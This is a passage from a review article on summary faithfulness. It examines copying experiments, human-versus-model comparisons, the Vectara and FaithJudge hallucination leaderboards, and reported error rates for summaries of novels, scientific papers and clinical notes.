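| Trained with Kang and Hashimoto's method | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Trained only on words a detector accepted | 78.2% | 86.3% |

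Kang and Hashimoto's method made headlines 3.8 points more faithful than ordinary training on all references, but it also raised coverage. Interpolating between the third and fourth groups gives an expected faithfulness of about 88% at that coverage, slightly above the method's 87.2%. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying more.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Along the same line, the increase in coverage from 76.1% to 79.6% corresponds to less than one point of faithfulness, so extra copying can account for only a small part of the 3.8-point gain. The comparison shows that choosing references by coverage works about as well as the more elaborate method. This may be because it also cleans the data, since a headline that takes most of its words from the source has less room for new facts. If so, the results for the four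 models reflect better references as well as more copying.

Ladhak's team also tried to improve faithfulness without more copying. They trained a detector on the workers' labels and used it to pick out the faithful headlines among the four models' outputs for each article. From these they chose the one that copied least. The chosen headlines had a coverage of 64.6% and a faithfulness of 84.2%, so they copied less than the headlines from the model trained on all references and were slightly more faithful. Based on the four models' results, faithfulness at that coverage would be about 82%, and a gap of two or three points is small for 200 articles. When the team used the workers' own labels instead of the detector, faithfulness reached 98% at similar coverage. That figure is somewhat inflated because the same labels were used both to choose and to score the headlines. Still, it suggests that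 for most articles at least one model had written a faithful headline without heavy copying.

### The same amount of copying, different training data

Dreyer and colleagues separated copying from training data by changing how much a finished model copied as it wrote. Their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a penalty for each unbroken run of words it takes from the article. For a run of n words, the penalty is

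$$2^{-n^2/h^2}$$

where h sets the strength. With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the summary's probability, and a run of eight words divides it by 16. Using the inverse of the penalty rewards copying instead. Since the model itself stays the same, any change in its error rate comes from how much it copies.

They applied this to versions of BART trained on different datasets, and scored abstractiveness from 0% for pure copying to 100% for entirely new wording. For the version trained on CNN and Daily Mail, the share of faithful sentences fell from 94.8% to 76.7% as abstractiveness rose from 10% to 71%, so there is a trade-off between the two even within a single model.

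But the choice of training data made a larger difference. At 50% abstractiveness, the CNN and Daily Mail version was 84.4% faithful and the BBC version 56.7%, according to the trend lines. The BBC figure is a slight extrapolation, because that version's abstractiveness stayed above 50%, at 56% or more, even with a strong reward for copying. The comparison also favoured the BBC version, because workers saw each article with its opening sentence restored, so a fact that appeared only in the reference counted as supported.

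The two datasets also differ in their articles and summary lengths, so unfaithful references may not explain the whole gap. A comparison within one dataset comes closer to isolating their effect. Multi-News pairs groups of news articles with summaries by professional editors, and Dreyer's team trained one version of BART on the first 800 words of each group and another on the first 500. The references were the same, but more of their content was missing from the shorter input. At 50% abstractiveness, the 800-word version was 68.9% faithful and the 500-word version 64.4%. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that training on the shorter input made the model hallucinate more. The 500-word version probably also had less text to draw on when summarising, which could account for some of the difference.

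## Have large language models made unfaithful summaries rare?

By 2023, some researchers believed that large language models had largely solved summarisation, and Pu and colleagues titled a paper that year *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. In 2026, Liu and colleagues replied that people still write more faithful summaries than models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both papers compare models with people, which doesn't show how often a model's summaries are wrong. Vectara's leaderboard comes closer to measuring this, with rates for well-known models ranging from about 1% to nearly 14%, depending on the model and the version of the test.

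### The case that models have caught up

Pu and colleagues had people compare human-written summaries with ones that models wrote from an instruction alone, without training on the dataset. People preferred the models' summaries, and Pu's team concluded that conventional summarisation research was no longer necessary. Liu and colleagues say the view that models also hallucinate less than people comes from this study and two others. They cite Goyal's 2022 study in support of that view, but its participants chose between three programs, so it shows that GPT-3 outperformed other programs, not people.

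Human-written reference summaries can also be easy to beat on faithfulness. In Maynez's sample, 77% of the BBC journalists' one-sentence summaries contained something that the rest of the article didn't support. A model that misreported one article in five and added no outside information would still be unreliable, even though its hallucination rate would be about a quarter of the journalists'.

Tianyi Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2024) by paying professional freelancers to write new references. Judges found the models' news summaries broadly comparable to the freelancers'. This result is more modest than Pu's, but the freelancers' summaries are a much better standard of comparison.

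### People against five models in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets, most of them very different from short news. For each of 1,820 documents, three crowd workers saw the source and six unlabelled summaries in random order, one written by a person and five by the models. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. Of the 787 people who took the qualifying test, 167 passed.

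The workers ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher than the human ones on coherence.

Liu's team also ran four programs that split each summary into atomic claims and check them. When the programs could consult both the source and the web, summaries written by people scored on average 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models', on a scale where 1 means every claim has support. The table's last two columns give the scores when the programs could consult only the source. The ratings in the table come from a sample of 24 documents per dataset.

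| Dataset | Source documents | People's lead in faithfulness rating | Claim score, people | Claim score, models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | 0.34 | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| SciNews | Research papers, summarised for general readers | 0.37 | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| DiverseSumm | Groups of news articles about one event | 0.32 | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| VISTA | Recorded scientific talks | 0.29 | 0.798 | 0.734 |
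| EurLexSum | European Union laws in 24 languages | 0.38 | 0.850 | 0.787 |

On the rating scale, a summary scores 5 if every claim is accurate and 3 if one or two statements are imprecise or weakly supported. The average lead of 0.34 points is real but small. If the steps between scores are even, it amounts to roughly one extra weak statement in every three to six summaries.

The claim scores look much worse for everyone, but they can't be taken as hallucination rates. If they were, a score of 0.78 would mean more than four unsupported claims in a 20-claim summary, and even the official summaries of European law would have three. More likely, the programs often fail to find the supporting passage in a long document.

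Such false alarms probably don't explain people's lead. Liu's team found that people use a more varied vocabulary than models and reorder the source material more, so a checker that wrongly flags paraphrase as invention would lower people's scores more. GPT-5.4, one of the five models compared, also did the checking for all four programs. Among the models, it had the highest source-only score on four of the five datasets. It may have scored its own summaries too highly, but that bias would also work against people.

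The models' ratings of one another's summaries provide clearer evidence of such bias. When Liu's team excluded each model's ratings of its own work, people's summaries scored 0.34 to 0.53 points higher on faithfulness than the models' did. Including those ratings alongside the other four judges' cut the lead to between 0.23 and 0.33. For Claude, the lead fell from 0.49 to 0.26. To move a five-judge average that far, Claude must have rated its own summaries about 1.15 points more favourably than the other judges did. The earlier test with FaithJudge showed little sign of such bias, but that judge was guided by human-labelled examples.

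The human ratings also have weaknesses. Some of the novels may exceed 100,000 characters, and a crowd worker can't easily check six summaries against a text that long. Agreement on faithfulness was good, with an alpha of 0.72 to 0.78 across the datasets, but Liu's team calculated it after excluding annotators who often disagreed with the rest. The study of short-story summaries showed that annotators can also agree because they all missed the same error.

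Another objection is that the models might have seen the reference summaries in training. To test this, Liu's team had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. People's lead on faithfulness grew on every dataset, to between 0.32 and 0.45 points. So the result doesn't depend on the published references, and ordinary people with enough time can write more faithful summaries than the models.

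The researchers also gave the five models their own unpublished paper and asked each for an abstract of 100 to 200 words. They found eight errors in total, at least one in each abstract. Claude wrote that the study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, but the study used Krippendorff's alpha. Gemini changed the name of one of the claim-checking programs from "FaStFact" to "FactCheck". One paper is a tiny sample, but it shows how models can get nearly everything right and still fail the strict test every time.

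### Do the two sides conflict?

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Those on news summaries mostly gave models one article at a time, and models may have caught up with people on that task while remaining behind on novels and legislation. DiverseSumm is the closest of Liu's datasets to ordinary news, and people's summaries were more faithful there too, but the task was to combine several articles and report where they disagreed. On research papers, people's lead in faithfulness was 0.26 points for the shortest third and 0.57 for the longest. None of Liu's datasets tests summaries of a single short news article, where the lead could be even smaller.

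Liu and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that earlier studies asked people which summary they preferred, and people chose the more fluent ones. This is plausible, since models did better on coherence. Yet the workers in Liu's study also ranked the summaries overall, and they ranked the human-written ones first. Having just rated informativeness and faithfulness separately, they may have paid more attention to content, but the wording of the question probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

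The other explanation is that source-only checks penalise people for adding helpful background. In Liu's results, this fits only the research papers. It can explain why a study of science writing would favour models, but it only weakly explains studies of news.

Knowing which side is right would not establish how often models write unfaithful summaries. Models could be worse than careful people and still make few errors, or they could match people who make many.

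### From 1,000 documents to 7,700

Vectara has published hallucination rates for summaries since 2023, using its own detector, HHEM. The company sells the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It keeps the test documents private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking whether the detector classified the summaries correctly.

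The first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) used about 1,000 documents. GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 3.5%, and the three Llama 2 models 5.1% to 5.9%. The best rates later fell to around 1%. Part of that fall may come from a change in the detector, from HHEM-1.0 on the original board to HHEM-2.1 by August 2025.

Vectara replaced the test in November 2025 because the top models' scores had become too close to tell apart. The new version has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult texts, such as a manual explaining which pins determine how an electronic device starts up. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, ignore what it already knows and keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length.

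On this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, which was Google's newest model at the time and much more capable, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. With this many articles, chance can change these rates by less than one percentage point in either direction.

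Refusals could distort the ranking more. Vectara excludes articles that a model declines to summarise from that model's rate, and a model is eligible for its list of the 25 best if it answered at least 95% of the time. If a model refused 5% of the articles and had a rate of 3.3% on the rest, its rate on all the articles would be 8.1% in the worst case, where it would have summarised every refused article unfaithfully.

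These are also rates for whole summaries. If a model's summaries contain 20 claims each and its errors are independent, a rate of 13.6% means that fewer than 1% of claims are unfaithful. Ding's annotators found many more problems in GPT-5's summaries of short passages, where 6% of individual sentences were clearly unfaithful. The two figures come from different texts and judges, so they don't contradict each other, but Ding's result is a reason not to treat 10% as an upper limit for GPT-5.

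### The same companies' models on three tests

FaithJudge provides a second set of rates. The poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* lists twelve models, whose tasks included answering questions and describing data as well as summarising. Few models appear on more than one of the three tests, so the table groups them by developer:

| Developer | Vectara, 2023 | Vectara, November 2025 | FaithJudge, 2025 |
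|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 3.0% | GPT-5: above 10% | GPT-4.1: 11.9%; GPT-4o: 15.9% |
| Google | – | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 3.3%; Gemini 3 Pro: 13.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 6.3%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | – | R1: above 10% | R1 (May 2025 version): 9.8% |
| Anthropic | – | Claude Sonnet 4.5: above 10% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 16.1% |
| xAI | – | Grok-4: above 10% | Grok-3: 15.3% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 5.1% | – | Llama 3.3 70B: 16.4% |

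GPT-5 has a higher rate in the table than GPT-4, although it is much more capable. Its rate comes from a test with longer and harder documents, a new prompt and a newer detector, so the table does not show that models got worse after 2023. Likewise, the FaithJudge rate for Llama 3.3 is three times the old Vectara rate for Llama 2, although Llama 3.3 is the better model. Depending on the test, a developer could truthfully report a rate of 3% or 15% for models of similar quality.

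The FaithJudge ranking also reports its percentages to more decimal places than its sample supports. All twelve percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 511, which gives margins of error of about two to four points. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 is therefore real, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a single response.

### Larger models are not reliably more faithful

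Vectara's early results showed that size matters little once a model can summarise competently. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had hallucination rates of 5.6%, 5.9% and 5.1%, which are within the margin of error of each other. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reports that Intel's own model with 7 billion parameters reached 2.8%, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Intel had an obvious reason to publicise this result, and a difference of 0.2 points on 1,000 documents is negligible, but matching GPT-4 was still notable for such a small model.

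The FaithJudge results are similar. Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) had a rate of 17.0%, compared with 16.4% for Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and 20.7% for Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). A summariser doesn't need to know much about the world when the source supplies the facts, and extra knowledge may even lead a model to add details that aren't in the source.

### Why some reasoning models score worse

More surprisingly, strong reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did worse than light ones on Vectara's new test. Vectara reports the pattern without testing an explanation for it.

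The closest comparison on the leaderboard is between two DeepSeek models. V3.2 was near the top, while R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek trained from an earlier V3 model, was above 10%. But V3.2 is also newer, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them.

FaithJudge does not show the same pattern. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro, R1 and o3-mini had hallucination rates of 6.7%, 9.8% and 12.5%, all well below GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which don't reason before answering. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes models unfaithful, but it doesn't rule out a problem specific to long or technical summaries, since FaithJudge uses different documents and tasks. o3-mini was also the judge, and it might accept the kinds of inference that other reasoning models make.

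Liu and colleagues came closest to testing experimentally whether reasoning causes hallucinations. For 120 documents, they asked their five models to list the source's main claims and find the evidence for each before writing the summary. People's summaries beat the models' on faithfulness in 65% of comparisons, against 68% with the ordinary prompt. Having the models check and revise a first draft reduced the figure to 64%. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning caused hallucinations. However, a prompt that asks for evidence is different from the training that produced R1, and the models may already have been reasoning without being asked.

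If reasoning itself isn't the cause, stronger models may be making more inferences. In Vectara's example from the device manual, the passage states that certain pins are reserved and should be "pulled down" (held at a low voltage). Drawing on its training data, a model might add that leaving them unconnected could cause errors at start-up. An engineer would probably agree, but the passage doesn't give that reason, so the addition is an extrinsic hallucination and breaks the prompt's rules.

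Other inferences are harder to classify. In the manual, if the first start-up method fails, the device tries the second, third and fourth in order. A summary stating that the device tries up to four methods would be faithful under the strict definition, which allows inference. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, though its detector checks only whether the source supports the summary. If that detector has trouble combining information from several sentences, it will penalise a model for correct conclusions.

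Longer summaries have more room for errors, so length may contribute to the gap between Gemini 3 Pro (13.6%) and Flash-Lite (3.3%), but it is unlikely to account for most of it. If the two models made errors at the same rate per claim, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need about 4.4 times as many claims as Flash-Lite's to produce that gap. The early leaderboard also offers little support for this explanation. The smallest Llama 2 model wrote 41% more words than the largest, 120 on average compared with 85, yet its hallucination rate was only half a percentage point higher.

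Copying could matter more. A light model that lifts the passage's plainest sentences will rarely be unfaithful, while a stronger model that rewrites and combines them is more likely to introduce errors. The 20% limit still allows a model to copy a fifth of an article. Dreyer's experiments with BART showed that the same model becomes less faithful as it copies less. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries but not how much of their wording comes from the source, so its published results cannot show whether copying explains the ranking.

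The detector's accuracy could also differ between the two models. If Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite were equally faithful, HHEM's false-alarm rate on faithful summaries would have to be about ten percentage points higher for Gemini 3 Pro. That would be a large bias, but not an implausible one given FaithJudge's false alarms on FaithBench. HHEM's open version did even worse on FaithBench, but the leaderboard uses a stronger commercial version (Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the two), so the open version's score doesn't show how biased the leaderboard might be.

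Two fairly cheap experiments would separate most of these explanations. People could check random samples of flagged and passed summaries from both Gemini models, marking correct inferences separately from inventions. Researchers could also run one model on the same articles with its reasoning switched on and off, keeping summary length and the amount of copied text equal. If the gap remained in both experiments, researchers could reasonably attribute it to reasoning.

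## Long, technical and clinical documents

Vectara's second test uses longer and harder articles than its first and gives higher hallucination rates, but Vectara also changed the prompt and the detector. Other researchers have tested models on novels, research papers and medical records. Their published rates range from about 1% to 75%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted.

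### Summaries of whole novels

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang et al., 2024) tested five models on summarising 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. Many of the novels were too long for a model to process at once, so a program divided each book into chunks, had the model summarise each chunk and then had it merge the results. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The researchers hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure to label each claim, with the text of the book at hand.

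| Model | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 13% | 11% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 17% | 11% |

The readers could not verify the remaining claims. Claude's hallucination rate is 2% if only unfaithful claims count and about 9% if every claim has to be fully supported. The readers rated every claim faithful in only five of the 130 summaries.

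These models date from early 2024, and current ones would probably do better. GPT-4 processed the books in chunks of 2,048 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo in chunks of up to 100,000, yet their shares of faithful claims were almost equal. Larger chunks made no obvious difference to faithfulness, though the models also differ in other ways.

Half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. One summary said that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business, whereas in the book the father bribes people to get him his dream job. LLM judges struggled with such claims. The best of them, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, had an F1 score of only 0.58 on unfaithful claims. (F1 combines the share of errors that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

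Readers also complained about missing information in 52% of Claude's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much weight to the ending. Some of the other models confused characters with people named in the author's biography or the dedication.

### Several documents at once

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave five models sets of two to ten documents and asked for bullet points on one subtopic. The documents were artificial news articles or conversations, each written to contain a known list of points. GPT-4o mini compared the models' bullet points with that list, and any bullet point that matched nothing on it counted as a hallucination. By this measure, up to 45% of the content for news and up to 75% for conversations was hallucinated.

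When the researchers checked over 700 bullet points by hand, most of the errors were generic remarks or points about a different subtopic, so the 75% does not mean that the models invented three-quarters of what they wrote. For news, fabrication accounted for between 0% and 9% of each model's errors, and misrepresented details for 9% to 37%. Even under the strict view, a dull or off-topic statement is acceptable if the source supports it, so the rate for the same summaries would be much lower.

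Going from two documents to ten changed the hallucination rate by no more than five percentage points for most models and by up to ten points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The extra documents hurt coverage more, as the models missed a larger share of the relevant points.

Belem and colleagues asked models to summarize subtopics that none of the documents discussed, and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so 71% of the time for news, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 21% of the time for conversations. The models gave this reply less often as the number of documents grew.

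### Errors towards the end of a summary

In the same study, later bullet points were less accurate than earlier ones, except for a weak start caused by opening remarks. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) examined this pattern in ordinary prose. Four fairly small models summarised Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, either in 100 to 200 words or at up to 30% of the article's length. A program split each sentence into atomic claims, and the open version of HHEM scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how well the source supported it. The researchers then averaged the scores within each fifth of the summary.

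The table gives the scores for long summaries of the 8,000-token articles. The last two columns show, in hundredths, how far the final fifth fell below the average of the other four. These two columns are averaged over all eight article lengths.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop, long summaries | Drop, short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
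| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

(The paper's main text prints GPT-4o mini's figures under Llama's name, but two tables in its appendix agree on which are Llama's.)

Yang and colleagues write that the drop in scores at the end of a summary is more severe in long summaries. Their figures support this for Llama and Qwen, but GPT-4o mini and Mistral had larger drops in short summaries. The length of the article made little difference. Llama's scores also tended to fall at the end when it summarised scientific papers, medical papers and government reports.

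One possible explanation is that summaries put the important material first and become vaguer later, whoever writes them. To test this, the researchers scored human-written summaries from CNN and Daily Mail. The scores for these summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while those for Llama's summaries fell below 0.6.

Their preferred explanation is that as a summary grows, more of the earlier text is the model's own, so the model may rely less on the source and more on what it has just written. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Llama's were nearly four times as high for the last sentence of a summary as for the first and middle ones. Mistral's were about equal, and its long summaries barely deteriorated. These results fit the explanation, but a comparison of two models can't establish a cause.

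Some of the apparent errors in last sentences may also come from the detector. Belem's team noticed that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to end with a "takeaway". A closing remark that a town has a rich and varied history may be a fair conclusion from the whole article, but no single passage entails it, so a detector that looks for one supporting passage will give it a low score. The highlights from CNN and Daily Mail are short factual statements and rarely need such a conclusion. A manual check of the last sentences would show how many contain real errors.

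Whatever the cause, the drop at the end shrank from 0.103 to 0.020 when Llama summarised chunks of a 7,000-token article separately and then merged the summaries.

### Science summaries that claim too much

A summary can get every detail of a study right and still misreport it by overgeneralizing the result. Suppose 120 patients who took a drug for twelve weeks slept longer than patients who took a placebo. The summary "The drug improves sleep" has the correct drug and effect, but it turns a result about one group into a claim about people in general.

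Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three such changes: dropping the quantity or the group ("parental warmth is protective"), moving a finding from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into advice. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and recorded whether each original and each summary contained at least one generalised conclusion. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 did. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did.

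| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that stressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models generalise more. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. The other 100 abstracts, from general science journals, provide less evidence about the models because 88 already contained a generalised conclusion.

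The researchers also had expert summaries of the full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of the experts' summaries of containing one. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the experts' rate.

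Under the strict definition, this is a faithfulness error, since a finding about 120 patients doesn't entail a claim about everyone. Checking facts one at a time can still miss it. In a question-answering measure, the question "What improves sleep?" would get the drug's name from both texts. A program that splits the summary into atomic claims might produce "the drug improves sleep", which an entailment model could easily mark as supported because the source has a sentence with nearly the same words. The missing limits aren't checked because they don't appear in the summary. Peters and Chin-Yee did not run any detectors, so nobody has measured how often detectors miss this error in their summaries.

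Peters and Chin-Yee also count very strictly. A change of tense is enough to count as widening a conclusion, although many editors would accept "the drug improves sleep" after a large and well-run trial. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so their figures show how often a model widened a conclusion, and some of those conclusions may well be true.

### Summaries of clinical trials

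More recent models also go beyond the evidence, even when instructed not to. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write separate summaries of 200 completed trials from a public registry for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompt prohibited information from outside the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six dimensions, where 3 is fully faithful, 2 is a minor problem and 1 is a clear violation.

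The summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, so at least 23 of the 51 scored 1. They averaged 2.29 for accuracy of numbers, 2.71 for balance between good and bad results, and 2.73 for handling of statistics. They were also rated on coverage of the trial's main outcomes and representation of its risks. Only one annotator rated them, so we can't tell how many of the violations another reader would have accepted as background, such as a phrase explaining how a drug works.

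Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with a small entailment model. Its scores had essentially no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. Williams argues that a plausible addition can get a high entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. But a good entailment model should class such an addition as neither entailed nor contradicted, so the failure may be due more to this small model, which had to compare each sentence with a whole trial record. Adding ten related research abstracts to the prompt raised the average entailment score by 0.0125. The increase was statistically significant, but because the scores didn't track unsupported claims, it doesn't show that those claims became rarer.

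### Notes from consultations and hospital stays

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest rate in this literature. Most of the team worked for Tortus AI, a London company, and the team tested its own system for generating clinical notes. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of the system and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They classed 44% of these hallucinations, or about one in every 150 sentences annotated, as major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

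The omission rate was 3.45%. Omission and hallucination rates have different denominators, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The human audits that Fox's team cited are better evidence that models leave out more than they invent. In those audits, omissions made up more than half of all errors in clinical notes.

Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, measured error rates per summary instead of per sentence. GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits, and 42% of its summaries contained a hallucination, 47% omitted relevant information, 10% reported something inaccurately, and 33% had no errors. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the care plan, and omissions in the history and physical examination. The errors had an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, and only three scored 4 ("potential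 for permanent harm") or higher.

The definition of hallucination can change such rates severalfold. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (2026) classified 1,190 phrases from rehabilitation reports. It counted 9.0% as hallucinations and another 19.7% as "deductions"; counting both as hallucinations would raise the rate to 28.7%. The hallucination rate also varied with the prompt. It was 1.4% when the report was generated section by section and 6.3% with a single overall prompt, which implies about 19% for the remaining phrases.

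The highest recent figure for software in hospital use comes from a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, described in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). Bodanki's team evaluated a summariser built into the record software of a seven-hospital system. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79% of them, or about seven per summary. A flag doesn't prove fabrication, though Yesil Science concludes that nearly one clinical fact in eight "was fabricated". The detector's results had matched physicians' judgements on 96.95% of 295 units, but those units came from only five summaries.

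The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of a patient's notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so ignoring many of them may be harmless, but we can't tell from this figure whether the tool chose the right ones. When users regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

### Do doctors make fewer errors?

The error rate of machine-written notes is hard to judge without knowing how often doctors make errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. In the study's preprint, Torres, Yukawa and colleagues report that the summaries were of similar overall quality, but that the model's contained more errors. The average potential for harm was low for both, at 0.84 out of 7 for the model and 0.36 for the physicians.

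A pilot at NYU Langone Health, with another 100 admissions, had a similar result. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Becker's Hospital Review). A doctor's review may therefore remove fewer errors than hospitals expect, because people trust a polished draft.

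The most favourable study of a tool in daily use is a ten-week pilot in which 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received AI drafts of discharge summaries every morning (Stanford, 2026). According to epocrates (2026), doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and saw no potential for harm in 88% of them and moderate potential in 1%. They reported missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and invented content in 2%. The doctors knew their patients, so they were well placed to notice errors. But they were also busy users of the drafts, and TechTarget reports that they overestimated how much time the tool saved them, so they may have overestimated its accuracy too.

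Asgari's team reports that its best prompts brought the rate of major errors below published rates for human note-taking. This is weaker evidence than the San Francisco comparison because the human rates came from other studies of different notes.

### Harder documents or different counting?

The clinical rates look irreconcilable until one sets out how each study obtained them:

| Study | Source | Judge | Unit | Share with a hallucination |
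|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultation transcripts | Clinicians | Sentence | 1.47% |
| Stanford pilot | Hospital records | Treating doctors | Summary | 2% invented, 20% mistaken |
| Rehabilitation reports | Rehabilitation records | Human reviewers | Phrase | 9.0% |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Hospital records | Detector | Small unit of content | 11.79% |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Emergency records | Human reviewers | Summary | 42% |

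The whole gap between Asgari's 1.47% and the 42% for emergency summaries could come from counting sentences in one case and documents in the other. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, about 42% of 37-sentence documents will contain at least one. If the emergency summaries were half that long, their rate per sentence would be about 3%, still much closer to Asgari's figure than 42% is.

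Much of the gap between the Stanford pilot and the emergency summaries comes from how the errors were categorized. Invented content appeared in 2% of the Stanford set and hallucinations in 42% of the emergency summaries, a ratio of 21. But the Stanford doctors classed most errors as factual mistakes, which the strict definition also covers. Combining the two categories gives 20% to 22% for Stanford and 42% to 52% for the emergency summaries, a ratio of about two. A twofold difference is unsurprising, since the Stanford pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model than GPT-4.

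The hospital tool's 11.79% is harder to explain away. A sentence usually contains several claims, so measuring Asgari's rate per claim would put it below 1.47% and widen the gap. If the five validated summaries were typical, detector errors would account for only about three of the twelve percentage points, even if every disagreement with the physicians was a false alarm. A patient's accumulated hospital notes are probably harder to summarise than one conversation, but the two studies also used different software. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026), a Japanese study, cautions against comparing its results with Asgari's for similar reasons. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) reviewed 21 sources but did not combine their rates.

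Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because the models and the judge stay the same. They suggest that the length of the source matters less than the kind of document. Yang's scores barely depended on length, and Belem's rates changed little between two documents and ten, though Liu's team found that models fell further behind people on longer research papers. Belem's models had rates 20 to 30 points higher on conversations than on news, but that gap depends on how partial matches are scored. Counting them as errors instead of successes changed the rates for conversations by about 30 points.

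## Answers drawn from supplied or retrieved documents

People who want a summary usually supply the document, while people who ask a question often rely on a program to find relevant documents and answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Chatbots with web search and Google's AI Overviews both work this way. Such a program can retrieve the wrong documents or misreport their contents, and published error rates don't always separate these two errors.

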